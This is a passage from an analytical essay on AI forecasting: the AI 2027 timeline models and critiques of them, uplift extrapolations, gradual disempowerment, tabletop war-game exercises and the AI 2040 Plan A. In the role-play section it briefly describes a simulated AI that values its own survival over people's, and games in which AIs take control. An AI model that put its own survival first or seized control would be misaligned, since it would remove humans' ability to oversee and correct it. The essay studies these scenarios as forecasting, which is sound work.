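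A model built after its conclusion was reached can still be a useful check, because it can fail to support that conclusion. Lifland's own median for broadly superhuman AI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 over the year before publication, partly because of this work. But the same people wrote the story and the model, and they knew the story's date when they chose the model's parameters, so the two are not independent evidence for 2027. Lifland later wrote that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent.

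The takeoff forecast was simpler than the later model. The team estimated how long humans would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. In an example Lifland gave from memory, humans would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, so a coder that made research five times as fast would shorten the step to about seven months. The team held the number of chips constant and took some of the speedups from surveys. Lifland considers the estimates of how long humans would need without AI the weakest part of the method, because it is hard even to know how to ask experts about them.

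### Doublings that keep getting shorter

To model acceleration, the AI Futures Project uses the same kind of curve as the OECD, on which the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. If the first doubling takes time *T* and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time the last one took, with *r* less than 1, all the doublings together take:

T + rT + r²T + … = T / (1 − r)

Lifland and Jurkovic started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and *r* = 0.9. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, at the start of 2029. The table shows the number of months from the same starting point for other values of *r*. It counts 2,000 hours as a year's work and leaves out any speedup from AI doing research.

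| Value of *r* | Months to Jurkovic's 1.5 months of work | Months to Lifland's 10 years of work | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 43 | 68 | 450 |
| 1 (exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |

If *r* is 0.8, it hardly matters whether replacing engineers requires a horizon of weeks or years, because AI passes both within two months. The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic almost disappears, but the forecast now depends on *r*, which is just as hard to measure. Raising *r* from 0.90 to 0.95 delays the date when the horizon becomes infinite by almost four years.

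The main argument for such a curve is that AI will eventually be better than humans at coding tasks of every length. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so such an AI's time horizon would be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. Lifland also argues that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning and correcting mistakes a little better, and those skills help with every part of every long task.

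These arguments support a bend in the curve at some point, but they do not show that it has already begun. Time horizons could grow exponentially until they reach a month and accelerate only after that. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months, and he concedes that a constant *r* bends the curve too much at short horizons. He kept it because he had not found a better curve that was as simple.

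In the first model, Lifland gave a 45% probability to shortening doublings, 45% to an exponential and 10% to lengthening doublings, while Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%. Both fixed *r* at 0.9. In the newer model, Lifland gives about 90% to shortening doublings, with a wide range of values for *r* and a median of 0.92. That range includes values such as 0.99, which produce a curve barely distinguishable from an exponential. The newer model also measures each doubling by the effective compute it takes instead of by calendar time, so a slowdown in chip purchases delays the whole curve.

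The choice can still shift forecasts by years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching to an exponential, with his other parameters unchanged, delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

### titotal's critique

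In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the first timelines model and its code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) objects above all to the shortening doublings. The formula T / (1 − r) doesn't include the present time horizon, so the curve would reach infinity on the same date even if AI could do only tasks that take people 15 nanoseconds. When a Reddit user ran the group's code with that horizon, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

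*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) answers this criticism by arguing that the length of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That would shift the whole curve later. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it means the forecast depends on knowing how doubling times change with capability, and the AI 2027 team had little data on that.

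titotal's best objection is about causes. Under the first model's median assumptions, AI would eventually go from tasks that take 1,000 years of work to tasks that take 10,000 years in about five weeks. titotal asked what would produce such a gain, since the company could not add many chips or staff in five weeks, and the model counted the help from AI researchers separately. Even an AI 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years to finish one of the 1,000-year tasks. The group never relied on this end of the curve, because its model switches to the takeoff forecast once coding is automated. Still, the example shows that a curve can keep producing numbers well after its causal path has run out.

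Past data could not determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the data about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible argument for trusting some data points more than others. Using Lifland's threshold of a 10-year time horizon, their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never. The AI 2027 team agreed with this part of the critique.

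Running the model backward exposed a bug, because it showed AI in 2022 slowing research to about 0.6 times its normal speed. The model was supposed to raise AI's speedup gradually from 1.1 to 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06. The model therefore greatly overstated how much AI sped up its own development in the years before full automation. Fixing this made the median nine months later.

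titotal also found that the second of the group's two timelines models did not use one of its own extrapolations. The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, the test of AI research tasks, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. They replied that the fit had informed their choice and that forecasters should adjust for things a curve leaves out. That is reasonable, but a reader who saw the fitted curve would have thought the date had more data behind it than it did. The team also conceded that a graph it had shared widely did not represent its model.

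Lifland and Kokotajlo did not at first expect the critique to move their median much. But after they fixed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, pointed out, and a few they found themselves, Lifland's median in the time horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

titotal and the team still disagree about whether a model like this is worth publishing. titotal thinks people should not base major decisions on a model with so little empirical support, and should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team replies that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who starts law school is betting that AI won't make the degree worthless before it pays off, even if they never estimate the odds. Both positions seem right, but for different uses of the model.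 A student who wants a plan that works under uncertainty has to consider early automation as one possibility, and the model is good enough for that. But the correction showed that it couldn't establish whether 2027 was more likely than 2030.

### The December 2025 revision

When the AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025, its dates moved again. With median parameters, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got shorter, or in September 2028 if they did not. The AI Futures Project now put it in December 2031, three to five years later. It divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

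- Less help from AI in research before full coding automation: two years.
- Slower expected growth in compute and staff: one year.
- Counting the chips that researchers need for experiments: one year.
- New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons: one year.

Fixing the bug titotal had found accounted for part of the first change. The old model had also ignored diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of research, the model doubled the rate of software progress permanently, even though researchers use up the easiest improvements first. Lifland gives the extreme case of an AI that works a million times as fast as people. It would transform AI research today, but would make hardly any progress if software were already almost as efficient as it could be.

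Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from METR's measurements, which showed time horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than the group expected. Most of the rest came from rethinking how AI research works. A forecast built on a causal model can therefore change by years without any surprising events, and a steady stream of new data would not have prevented this change. The new date was still within Lifland's original 80% interval of 2025 to 2039. That range was more trustworthy than the median, although readers mostly remembered the year in the title.

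The revision also slowed the forecast takeoff. The old model had assumed that each doubling of AI's research speedup would take about 0.7 times as long as the last, even without more chips. The group now estimated how quickly research taste improves from how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills, which gave a less explosive result. By the time of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder had also moved, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

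### Measuring uplift instead of time horizons

Because forecasts depended so much on the shape of the time horizon curve, forecasters looked for a method that didn't use it. Thomas Kwa at METR built a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It starts from the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI finishes those tasks almost instantly, people can concentrate on the rest, and research goes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half of the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Kwa assumed that the share was between a quarter and a half in January 2026 and that it would rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grew.

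Kwa's model leaves out the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, and AI in the model never automates research completely. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. This suggests that forecasting very capable AI in the early 2030s doesn't require assuming a faster-than-exponential curve. However, the result is weaker evidence than an independent forecast would be, because Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model and spent only about 15 hours on the work. The model also assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026. The date depends mostly on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and on how much extra capability it takes to automate more tasks, and Kwa had to make educated guesses about both.

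Kokotajlo had wanted to extrapolate coding uplift since 2025 but lacked the data. In August 2026 he and his colleagues tried it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtracted 1 to get the part AI adds, and assumed this part would keep doubling. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that it would be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Growing the part AI adds from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that is 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

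| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 4.2 | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |

The end point matters much less here than it did for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, adds only four months to the forecast, whereas the disagreement over the required time horizon shifted the forecast by more than two years on an exponential curve. The present level of uplift matters more. The low figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that probably understated the uplift, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate their uplift.

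The same company's surveys give the shorter doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part that AI added grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. But by the later survey the staff had Mythos, a model well ahead of the company's usual trend. The forecasters corrected for this by treating Mythos as if it had come out when the trend would have reached it, which gives 3.5 months. This correction assumes that Mythos was only temporarily ahead. If it was the start of lasting acceleration, even 3.5 months may be too long. If staff always exaggerate what AI adds by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because colleagues he trusts thought progress was slower.

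On its own, this calculation is another extrapolated trend, so a shortage of chips would not change its result. The full model uses the present uplift and its doubling time to work out how coding ability rises with effective compute, then adjusts the pace of progress for changes in chip supply, hiring and AI's own research.

Both versions need reliable measurements of uplift, which are getting harder to obtain. To measure uplift properly, researchers have to compare engineers who use AI with similar engineers who do not. METR has had trouble doing this because, as its former employee Daniel Filan told Lifland on AXRP, engineers no longer want to give up their AI.

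## How human reactions change the path

The AI Futures Model includes chips, researchers and software, but not voters or regulators. Until August 2026, its forecasters had not settled whether their dates allowed for anyone slowing AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but the group had thought little about it, and some forecasters had assumed the dates did not. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

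Each date is therefore a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if some condition holds. A prediction also has to cover the cases where the condition fails. Suppose a reader accepts the 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at full speed, but sees a 30% chance that governments slow development before then, which would cut the chance of an Automated Coder to 20%. The reader's prediction is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Another reader who accepts the same conditional forecasts but puts the chance of a slowdown at 70% gets 32%. The two readers could not tell from their predictions alone that they disagree only about how likely governments are to slow development.

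The condition makes the forecast harder to check. If governments cap training runs in 2028 and no Automated Coder has arrived by 2030, nobody learns whether 60% was too high. The condition is also a little vague. If a company held back a model for six months of safety tests, readers would have to decide whether that still counts as full speed. The condition is still a sensible choice, because the group knows more about AI research than about politics, and some of AI 2027's clearest errors so far concern public attention and the Chinese government. The forecasters can also change the condition. Their model now simulates the leading company's training runs, so they can estimate how a policy that cut the available compute would change the dates.

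A scenario writer also has to say what companies, governments and the public would do as AI improves, because their choices can change the technical trends the scenario started from.

### Gradual disempowerment

The takeoff in AI 2027 lasts about a year, so most people have little time to react. Reactions matter more in slower scenarios. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control of its future without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. AI replaces workers and then economic decision-makers, and it produces more and more of the culture. Governments come to rely on AI and need their citizens' participation less. People lose influence until institutions no longer serve them, and by then they cannot regain it.

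Kasirzadeh published a related scenario the same year, in which smaller harms accumulate. AI manipulates people, helps attackers, spreads surveillance, disrupts the economy and erodes rights. These harms weaken institutions and worsen one another until society collapses.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios include feedback that reinforces the trend and leave out feedback that resists it. Job losses, for example, might weaken unions, which would make the next round of automation easier. They might also anger voters, who could elect a government that taxes or restricts automation. A scenario with only the first kind of feedback will slide toward catastrophe almost by construction. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this makes both scenarios less plausible, and proposes several social mechanisms that could redirect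 them:

- Interpretation: People act on what they believe about AI. If customers believe a sound bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Workers who blame AI for layoffs will likewise act on that belief, even if the layoffs had another cause.
- Mobilization: People who lose from AI organize against it, and those who depend on it organize to defend it. Jedlička's precedents include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and his recent examples include the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023.
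- Lock-in: Early choices become hard to reverse. Britain settled its dispute over railway gauges with a law in 1846. Decisions about releasing open-weight models could shape AI for a long time in the same way.
- Divergence: The US, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions, so AI will spread through them at different speeds. That counts against a single, worldwide loss of influence.
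- Attachment and reactance: People form bonds with AI companions, but they also push back when they feel that something threatens their freedom. In one experiment that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not even speak, and turned to them for security when their mothers were away.

Jedlička then separates two events that most writers treat as one. A technological singularity is the arrival of a certain kind of AI, such as one that rapidly improves itself. A "social singularity" is a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect such AI. The social break can come first. Suppose voters become convinced that AI will take most office jobs within two years, and a new government freezes data center construction. The AI they feared might then arrive much later or not at all. Jedlička reserves the term for reactions strong enough to redirect AI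 development, so protest alone would not qualify.

Scenario writers can therefore include a break in the trend that needs no technical cause. In this example, forecasters who watched only benchmarks and algorithms would see the trend change but find nothing in the technology to explain it.

### Whether resistance changes the outcome

Jedlička's historical cases are good evidence that people resist disruptive technology, but weaker evidence that resistance works. The Luddites did not stop the power loom. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, and notes that a failed uprising can even strengthen the order it attacks. Conflict could therefore make the path much rougher than Kulveit and colleagues suggest and still leave people without influence at the end. Resistance has to succeed on a large share of the paths to make that endpoint less likely.

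Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance will weaken as AI improves. By Jedlička's account, *Gradual Disempowerment* considers revolution and assumes that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. This is worth taking seriously because governments have often given way to their citizens when they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A strike does little harm to a government if AI does the work, and an army of machines might not refuse an order to fire. Political pressure depends on how many people object and how much each can do about it. If the number of objectors doubles over a decade while each loses three-quarters of their leverage, the pressure falls by half.

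On this view, people have the most power to resist early, when AI has done the least harm and few are angry. Jedlička's point about anticipation supports the critique, because people who expect to lose their jobs can organize while employers still need them. So the critique is probably strongest for the next several years, and it weakens the longer people wait to react.

The other reply is that the scenario was always conditional. The paper argues that the loss of influence could happen, and that preventing it would take international coordination, regulation and a great deal of research. That assumes people can resist if they make the effort. If the scenario describes what happens when they don't, most of Jedlička's critique doesn't apply. But the paper goes too far when it also attributes the danger to "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", because organized opposition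 to AI is a current trend too.

One weakness of Jedlička's mechanisms is that they can support opposite predictions. Attachment could lead millions of people to defend AI, while reactance could lead millions to want it banned. Jedlička gives no way to tell which group would win, concedes that the timing of upheavals is very hard to predict, and leaves it to later research to turn the mechanisms into a procedure for writing scenarios. For planners who already have hundreds of combinations to sort, the framework adds more without helping to narrow them down. It works better as a check on a finished scenario, where the writer can ask who would lose from each step and what they could do to stop it.

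### Role-play exercises

A writer who decides alone how people will react tends to have everyone behave as the plot requires. Role-play exercises give these decisions to other people, each of whom plays a government, company or other group and pursues its goals, while a facilitator works out the consequences. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced a game of this kind for AI, partly to find branch points.

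That game became Intelligence Rising, in which players act for the US, China and AI developers in a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did the difficulty of making them hold. Because these patterns come from the facilitators' memories, they are more useful for suggesting branch points than for estimating how often each branch would occur.

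The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. The exercise takes about four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. It begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose that moment because it is the last one in the story that seems to them anywhere near a robust prediction. They expect governments to consider extreme measures after that point.

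In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in an afternoon-long simulation. About a dozen people took part, in roles including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace set out in AI 2027. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, which produced an AI that bore no ill will toward people but would choose its own survival over theirs.

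Most games end with superintelligence, and the AI does what its makers intended in some games but not others. Some governments hardly react and leave the leading company in charge. Every game has had cyberattacks, some have had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated into a world war.

The games can also reveal consequences that a lone writer might miss. In one, missile strikes on data centers destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most new chips, became more important because each month's production was now a larger share of the remaining stock. For instance, if a month's output had been 3% of the stock, destroying four-fifths of the stock would raise that share to 15%. A new AI design that ran much better on a different kind of chip would have a similar effect, since the old stock would lose much of its value.

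Reading the results as probabilities would be a mistake, because the players are mostly people who already think about AI and they all start from the same crisis. With only 30 games, an outcome that has a 5% chance in each game also has about a one in five chance of never appearing. The rules set the pace of AI progress in advance, so the games explore what people might do if AI 2027 is right about that pace, not whether it is right. AI 2027 itself drew on more than a dozen of these exercises, so a game that resembles its story is hardly independent support for it.

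Nobody can play a superintelligence convincingly. Adler expected a real one to come up with better plans than his, which suggests that the games understate what such an AI could do. Another player thought the games might overstate how easily it could persuade people. Whether players' cleverest ideas succeed also depends on quick rulings by a busy facilitator. With only a dozen players, a game has little room for the groups Jedlička thinks scenarios neglect. It is much harder to play 10 million office workers deciding whether to strike than to play a president.

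### AI 2040: a recommended future

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that depends almost entirely on human decisions. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the story as a recommendation rather than a prediction, but calls it "plausible enough to aim for".

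Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, summarizes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). After several alarming AI releases, an American president proposes that both countries regulate AI jointly. They take control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. AI then improves under a shared limit on its abilities. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause development when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment. Once confident that the AI has the goals they intended, they give it final control over things like nuclear weapons and resume development toward superintelligence.

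The delay cannot last forever, because the plan assumes that both sides cheat. If China hid the missing 1.5% of its chips, a secret project would, by the plan's estimate, need a little over a decade to become dangerous. Agreements also break down, and Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The length of the delay therefore rests on a causal argument about how long the deal could hold.

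Plan A is in effect a conditional forecast. It stipulates that America, its audience, acts wisely, and then tries to predict what every other country would do. Those countries have to behave believably and thwart America where they have reason to. China agrees to the deal partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group calls this "scenario scrutiny", because many ambitious plans prove unworkable when someone works through how governments would carry them out.

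In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argued that it is still good to recommend the right course to people who are unlikely to listen. Advice would be of little use if it were limited to what a government was already likely to do. But a scenario should stipulate only choices that its audience could make. "America" in this scenario is a series of presidents and congresses, and a deal struck in 2029 would have to survive two presidential elections before 2040.

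The scenario's predictions are open to ordinary criticism. One reader of the announcement noticed that American leaders in the scenario think about AI much as safety researchers do by 2028, and that the government never takes over the AI companies, although voters might like that. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, another critic argued that controlling chips will not be enough if researchers publish a method for training superhuman AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that the plan does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. His defense of openness is reasonable, but a large enough jump in efficiency would still make the inspections nearly useless, because anyone could hide the few chips they needed.

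Two variants of the tabletop exercise differed in which country had a competent government that was very worried about AI. In one, as in Plan A, it was the US, which led an agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other it was China, and the AIs won easily. China had nothing to offer an America that was ahead and did not want to stop, and it could not even win Brazil's support. One player who took part in both games concluded that China has much less leverage. Each variant was played only once, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, but the results suggest that Plan A depends heavily on its assumption that the worried and competent government is the American one.

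The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Whether those odds are good enough depends on how much harm a failed attempt would do. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if nobody tries for a deal and 15% if a deal holds. If a collapsed deal did no harm, any chance of success would justify trying. But the world would have more chips after a few years of the deal, so a new race would go faster. If that raised the chance of catastrophe after a collapse to 55%, an attempt would be worth making only if it had more than a 12.5% chance of success.

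To address this problem, the plan requires the countries to destroy the data centers built since the deal if the deal breaks down. If this rule reduced the 55% to 52%, an attempt would need only about a 5% chance of success. The plan's own estimate of 5% to 20% is not directly comparable with these thresholds, because it includes the chance that no government ever tries. A recommended future is therefore plausible enough to aim for if its audience could take the steps, other people would respond roughly as described, and the chance of success is high enough to justify the harm a failed attempt could do.

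### Forecasts that change what they predict

The AI Futures Project published Plan A to influence governments, but even a forecast meant only to describe what will happen can influence people. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people to AI, which may speed up its development. Pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make officials complacent.

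Moore's law is an example of how human reactions can change a technology's path. It began as Gordon Moore's observation of how fast chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies worked to keep up with it because they expected their competitors to. Moore came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. That complicates any scenario that uses Moore's law as a precedent for steady progress, as the OECD's does. The trend lasted partly because people believed in it, so a loss of confidence could end a similar trend in AI before it reaches physical limits.

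A forecast can also be self-defeating. Jedlička expects this of the technological singularity, since people who believe it is coming may mobilize to prevent it. AI 2027 could make its own scenario either less or more likely. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. An official who reads it might want to slow AI development for fear of losing control, or speed it up for fear of China.

In principle, forecasters can account for how people will react to their forecasts. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precautions to lower the real chance by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the precautions will lower the real chance to 30%. The accurate forecast is 40%, since 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one can be accurate.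 For example, a sound bank survives if everyone expects it to, but fails if everyone expects a run.

Nobody knows how much human reactions will change the path of AI, or even whether they will speed it up or slow it down. These reactions also make failed forecasts hard to judge. If governments slow AI down in 2028 and superintelligence does not arrive by the forecast date, forecasters can say that their warning worked, and critics can say that it was never going to arrive. A conditional forecast settles part of this argument in advance. If forecasters have published dates that assume no slowdown, and have listed the government actions that would count as one, they cannot blame a missed date on politics unless one of those actions took place.

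## What counts as a discontinuous jump in AI capability

People react to AI partly according to how suddenly it seems to improve, but they use the word "jump" for at least four different things:

- A rise in level: AI suddenly gets ahead of its trend, then goes on improving at the old rate.
- A lasting acceleration: AI improves faster from some date onward, perhaps without any single surprising model.
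- A threshold: AI improves smoothly but becomes useful or dangerous quite abruptly. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 100-step task about 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time.
- A private advance: a company improves its AI gradually, and outsiders see the result all at once.

Only a sudden rise in the level of capability is a discontinuity in the strict sense. If it brings a model four months early, planners lose four months of preparation, but only once. If the pace of progress doubles instead, they have half as long to prepare for everything that follows. Planners could have foreseen the crossing of a threshold by watching the right measure, but only a company's own staff could have foreseen an advance it made in private.

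One event can combine several of these. In 1987, a new material raised the highest known superconducting temperature far above its trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

The superconductor figures come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a research group's survey of the history of technology. The group measures a jump by how early the progress arrived:

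lead = (actual level − expected level) / expected gain per year

If scores on a test rise by 15 points a year and a new model scores 5 points above the trend, its lead is four months. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the lead is the number of extra doublings multiplied by the doubling time. If time horizons double every 129 days, a model with twice the expected time horizon has a lead of 129 days.

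AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It counted an advance 10 years ahead of the earlier trend as a moderate jump and one 100 years ahead as a large jump, and found 88 jumps of at least 10 years, 39 of them large. Some came from sparse data, so the group also judged whether the trend was clear enough to show that the new point was well outside it. Twenty jumps met this test, including 14 large ones produced by ten events. Grace (2020) counts five more events that caused clear jumps of 10 to 100 years, and 48 that caused less certain ones.

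| Measure | Event | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive energy per unit of weight | Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 |
| Speed of a message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | New material, 1987 | 140 |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 19 |
| Ratings of chess programs, 1984–2018 | None | Under 10 |
| Errors in image recognition | AlexNet, 2012 | Under 10 |

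The neural network AlexNet persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, so its place in the table may seem surprising. The group had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with, a weak basis for a trend.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. Even in this selection, these jumps accounted for only 14% of the average trend's total progress. A forecaster with no other information should therefore expect a trend to continue in most years, but should not be very surprised if it jumps once.

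These thresholds are too high for AI. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points. That is almost four times the distance between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the leading model of June 2026. A more useful threshold would depend on how long people need to respond. If a regulator takes a year to write a rule, a six-month jump uses up half that time, although AI Impacts would not count it.

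### How the choice of measure matters

The size of a jump depends on the metric and the expected trend. The SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and against a curve that allows for this, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

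Jumps were also more common in measures of a single feature, such as a product's size. The group found at least one jump in 81% of its trends for product features, but in only two of the six trends that approximated what a product was for. An engineer can make one feature much better by giving up others, such as by leaving the floors out of a tower to make it very tall. Similarly, a company could train a model heavily for one benchmark and produce a jump on it with little change on others.

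AI researchers have also disputed whether apparent jumps depend on how ability is measured. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer.

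Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model's chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's scores improve steadily when testers give credit for each correct digit, but stay near zero and then rise rapidly when testers accept only fully correct answers.

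Later work found that scoring did not explain every apparent jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text during training fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) showed that smaller models' results after extra training on a task can be used to predict when larger models will manage it without that training. This worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute, which is roughly a year's warning at recent rates of growth.

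An abrupt rise in scores is poor evidence that AI changed abruptly. The rise can still matter a great deal. An accountant, for example, cannot use a sum with one wrong digit. To get warning of a jump, forecasters should look for measures that give partial credit, and to learn its effects they should look at complete tasks.

### The 2026 scores

Several AI scores rose remarkably quickly in 2026, for different reasons.

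| Series | Change | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% in March to 79% in November | Threshold; no earlier trend |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026 | Threshold, probably with acceleration |
| Famous open problems in mathematics | 32 of 100 solved in six months | Jump in the count, probably from a threshold |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year, then 14 | Jump and acceleration in 2024; November 2026 unclear |
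| METR's time horizon | Doubling about every four months | Acceleration in 2024; now near the test's limit |

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Because the test was new, there is no earlier trend for calculating how far ahead of schedule that score came, and results from two dates eight months apart are not enough to tell a single leap from a steep climb. Changing the setup can also change a model's score by about 30 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

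The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues reported a best score of 2.5% when they introduced it in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The score therefore rose by about 18 points in the first eleven months and another 20 in the last two, when the monthly rate of increase was about six times as high.

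But percentage points exaggerate the change. When a test's tasks are of similar difficulty, scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, so a given improvement adds more points in the middle of the range than at the bottom. Forecasters can allow for this by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. On this scale, AI gained 2.3 units in the first eleven months and 1.0 in the last two, so the later pace was about twice as fast. That is still a large increase, but it rests on only three scores, and Opus 5.5 is a smaller model than Fable.

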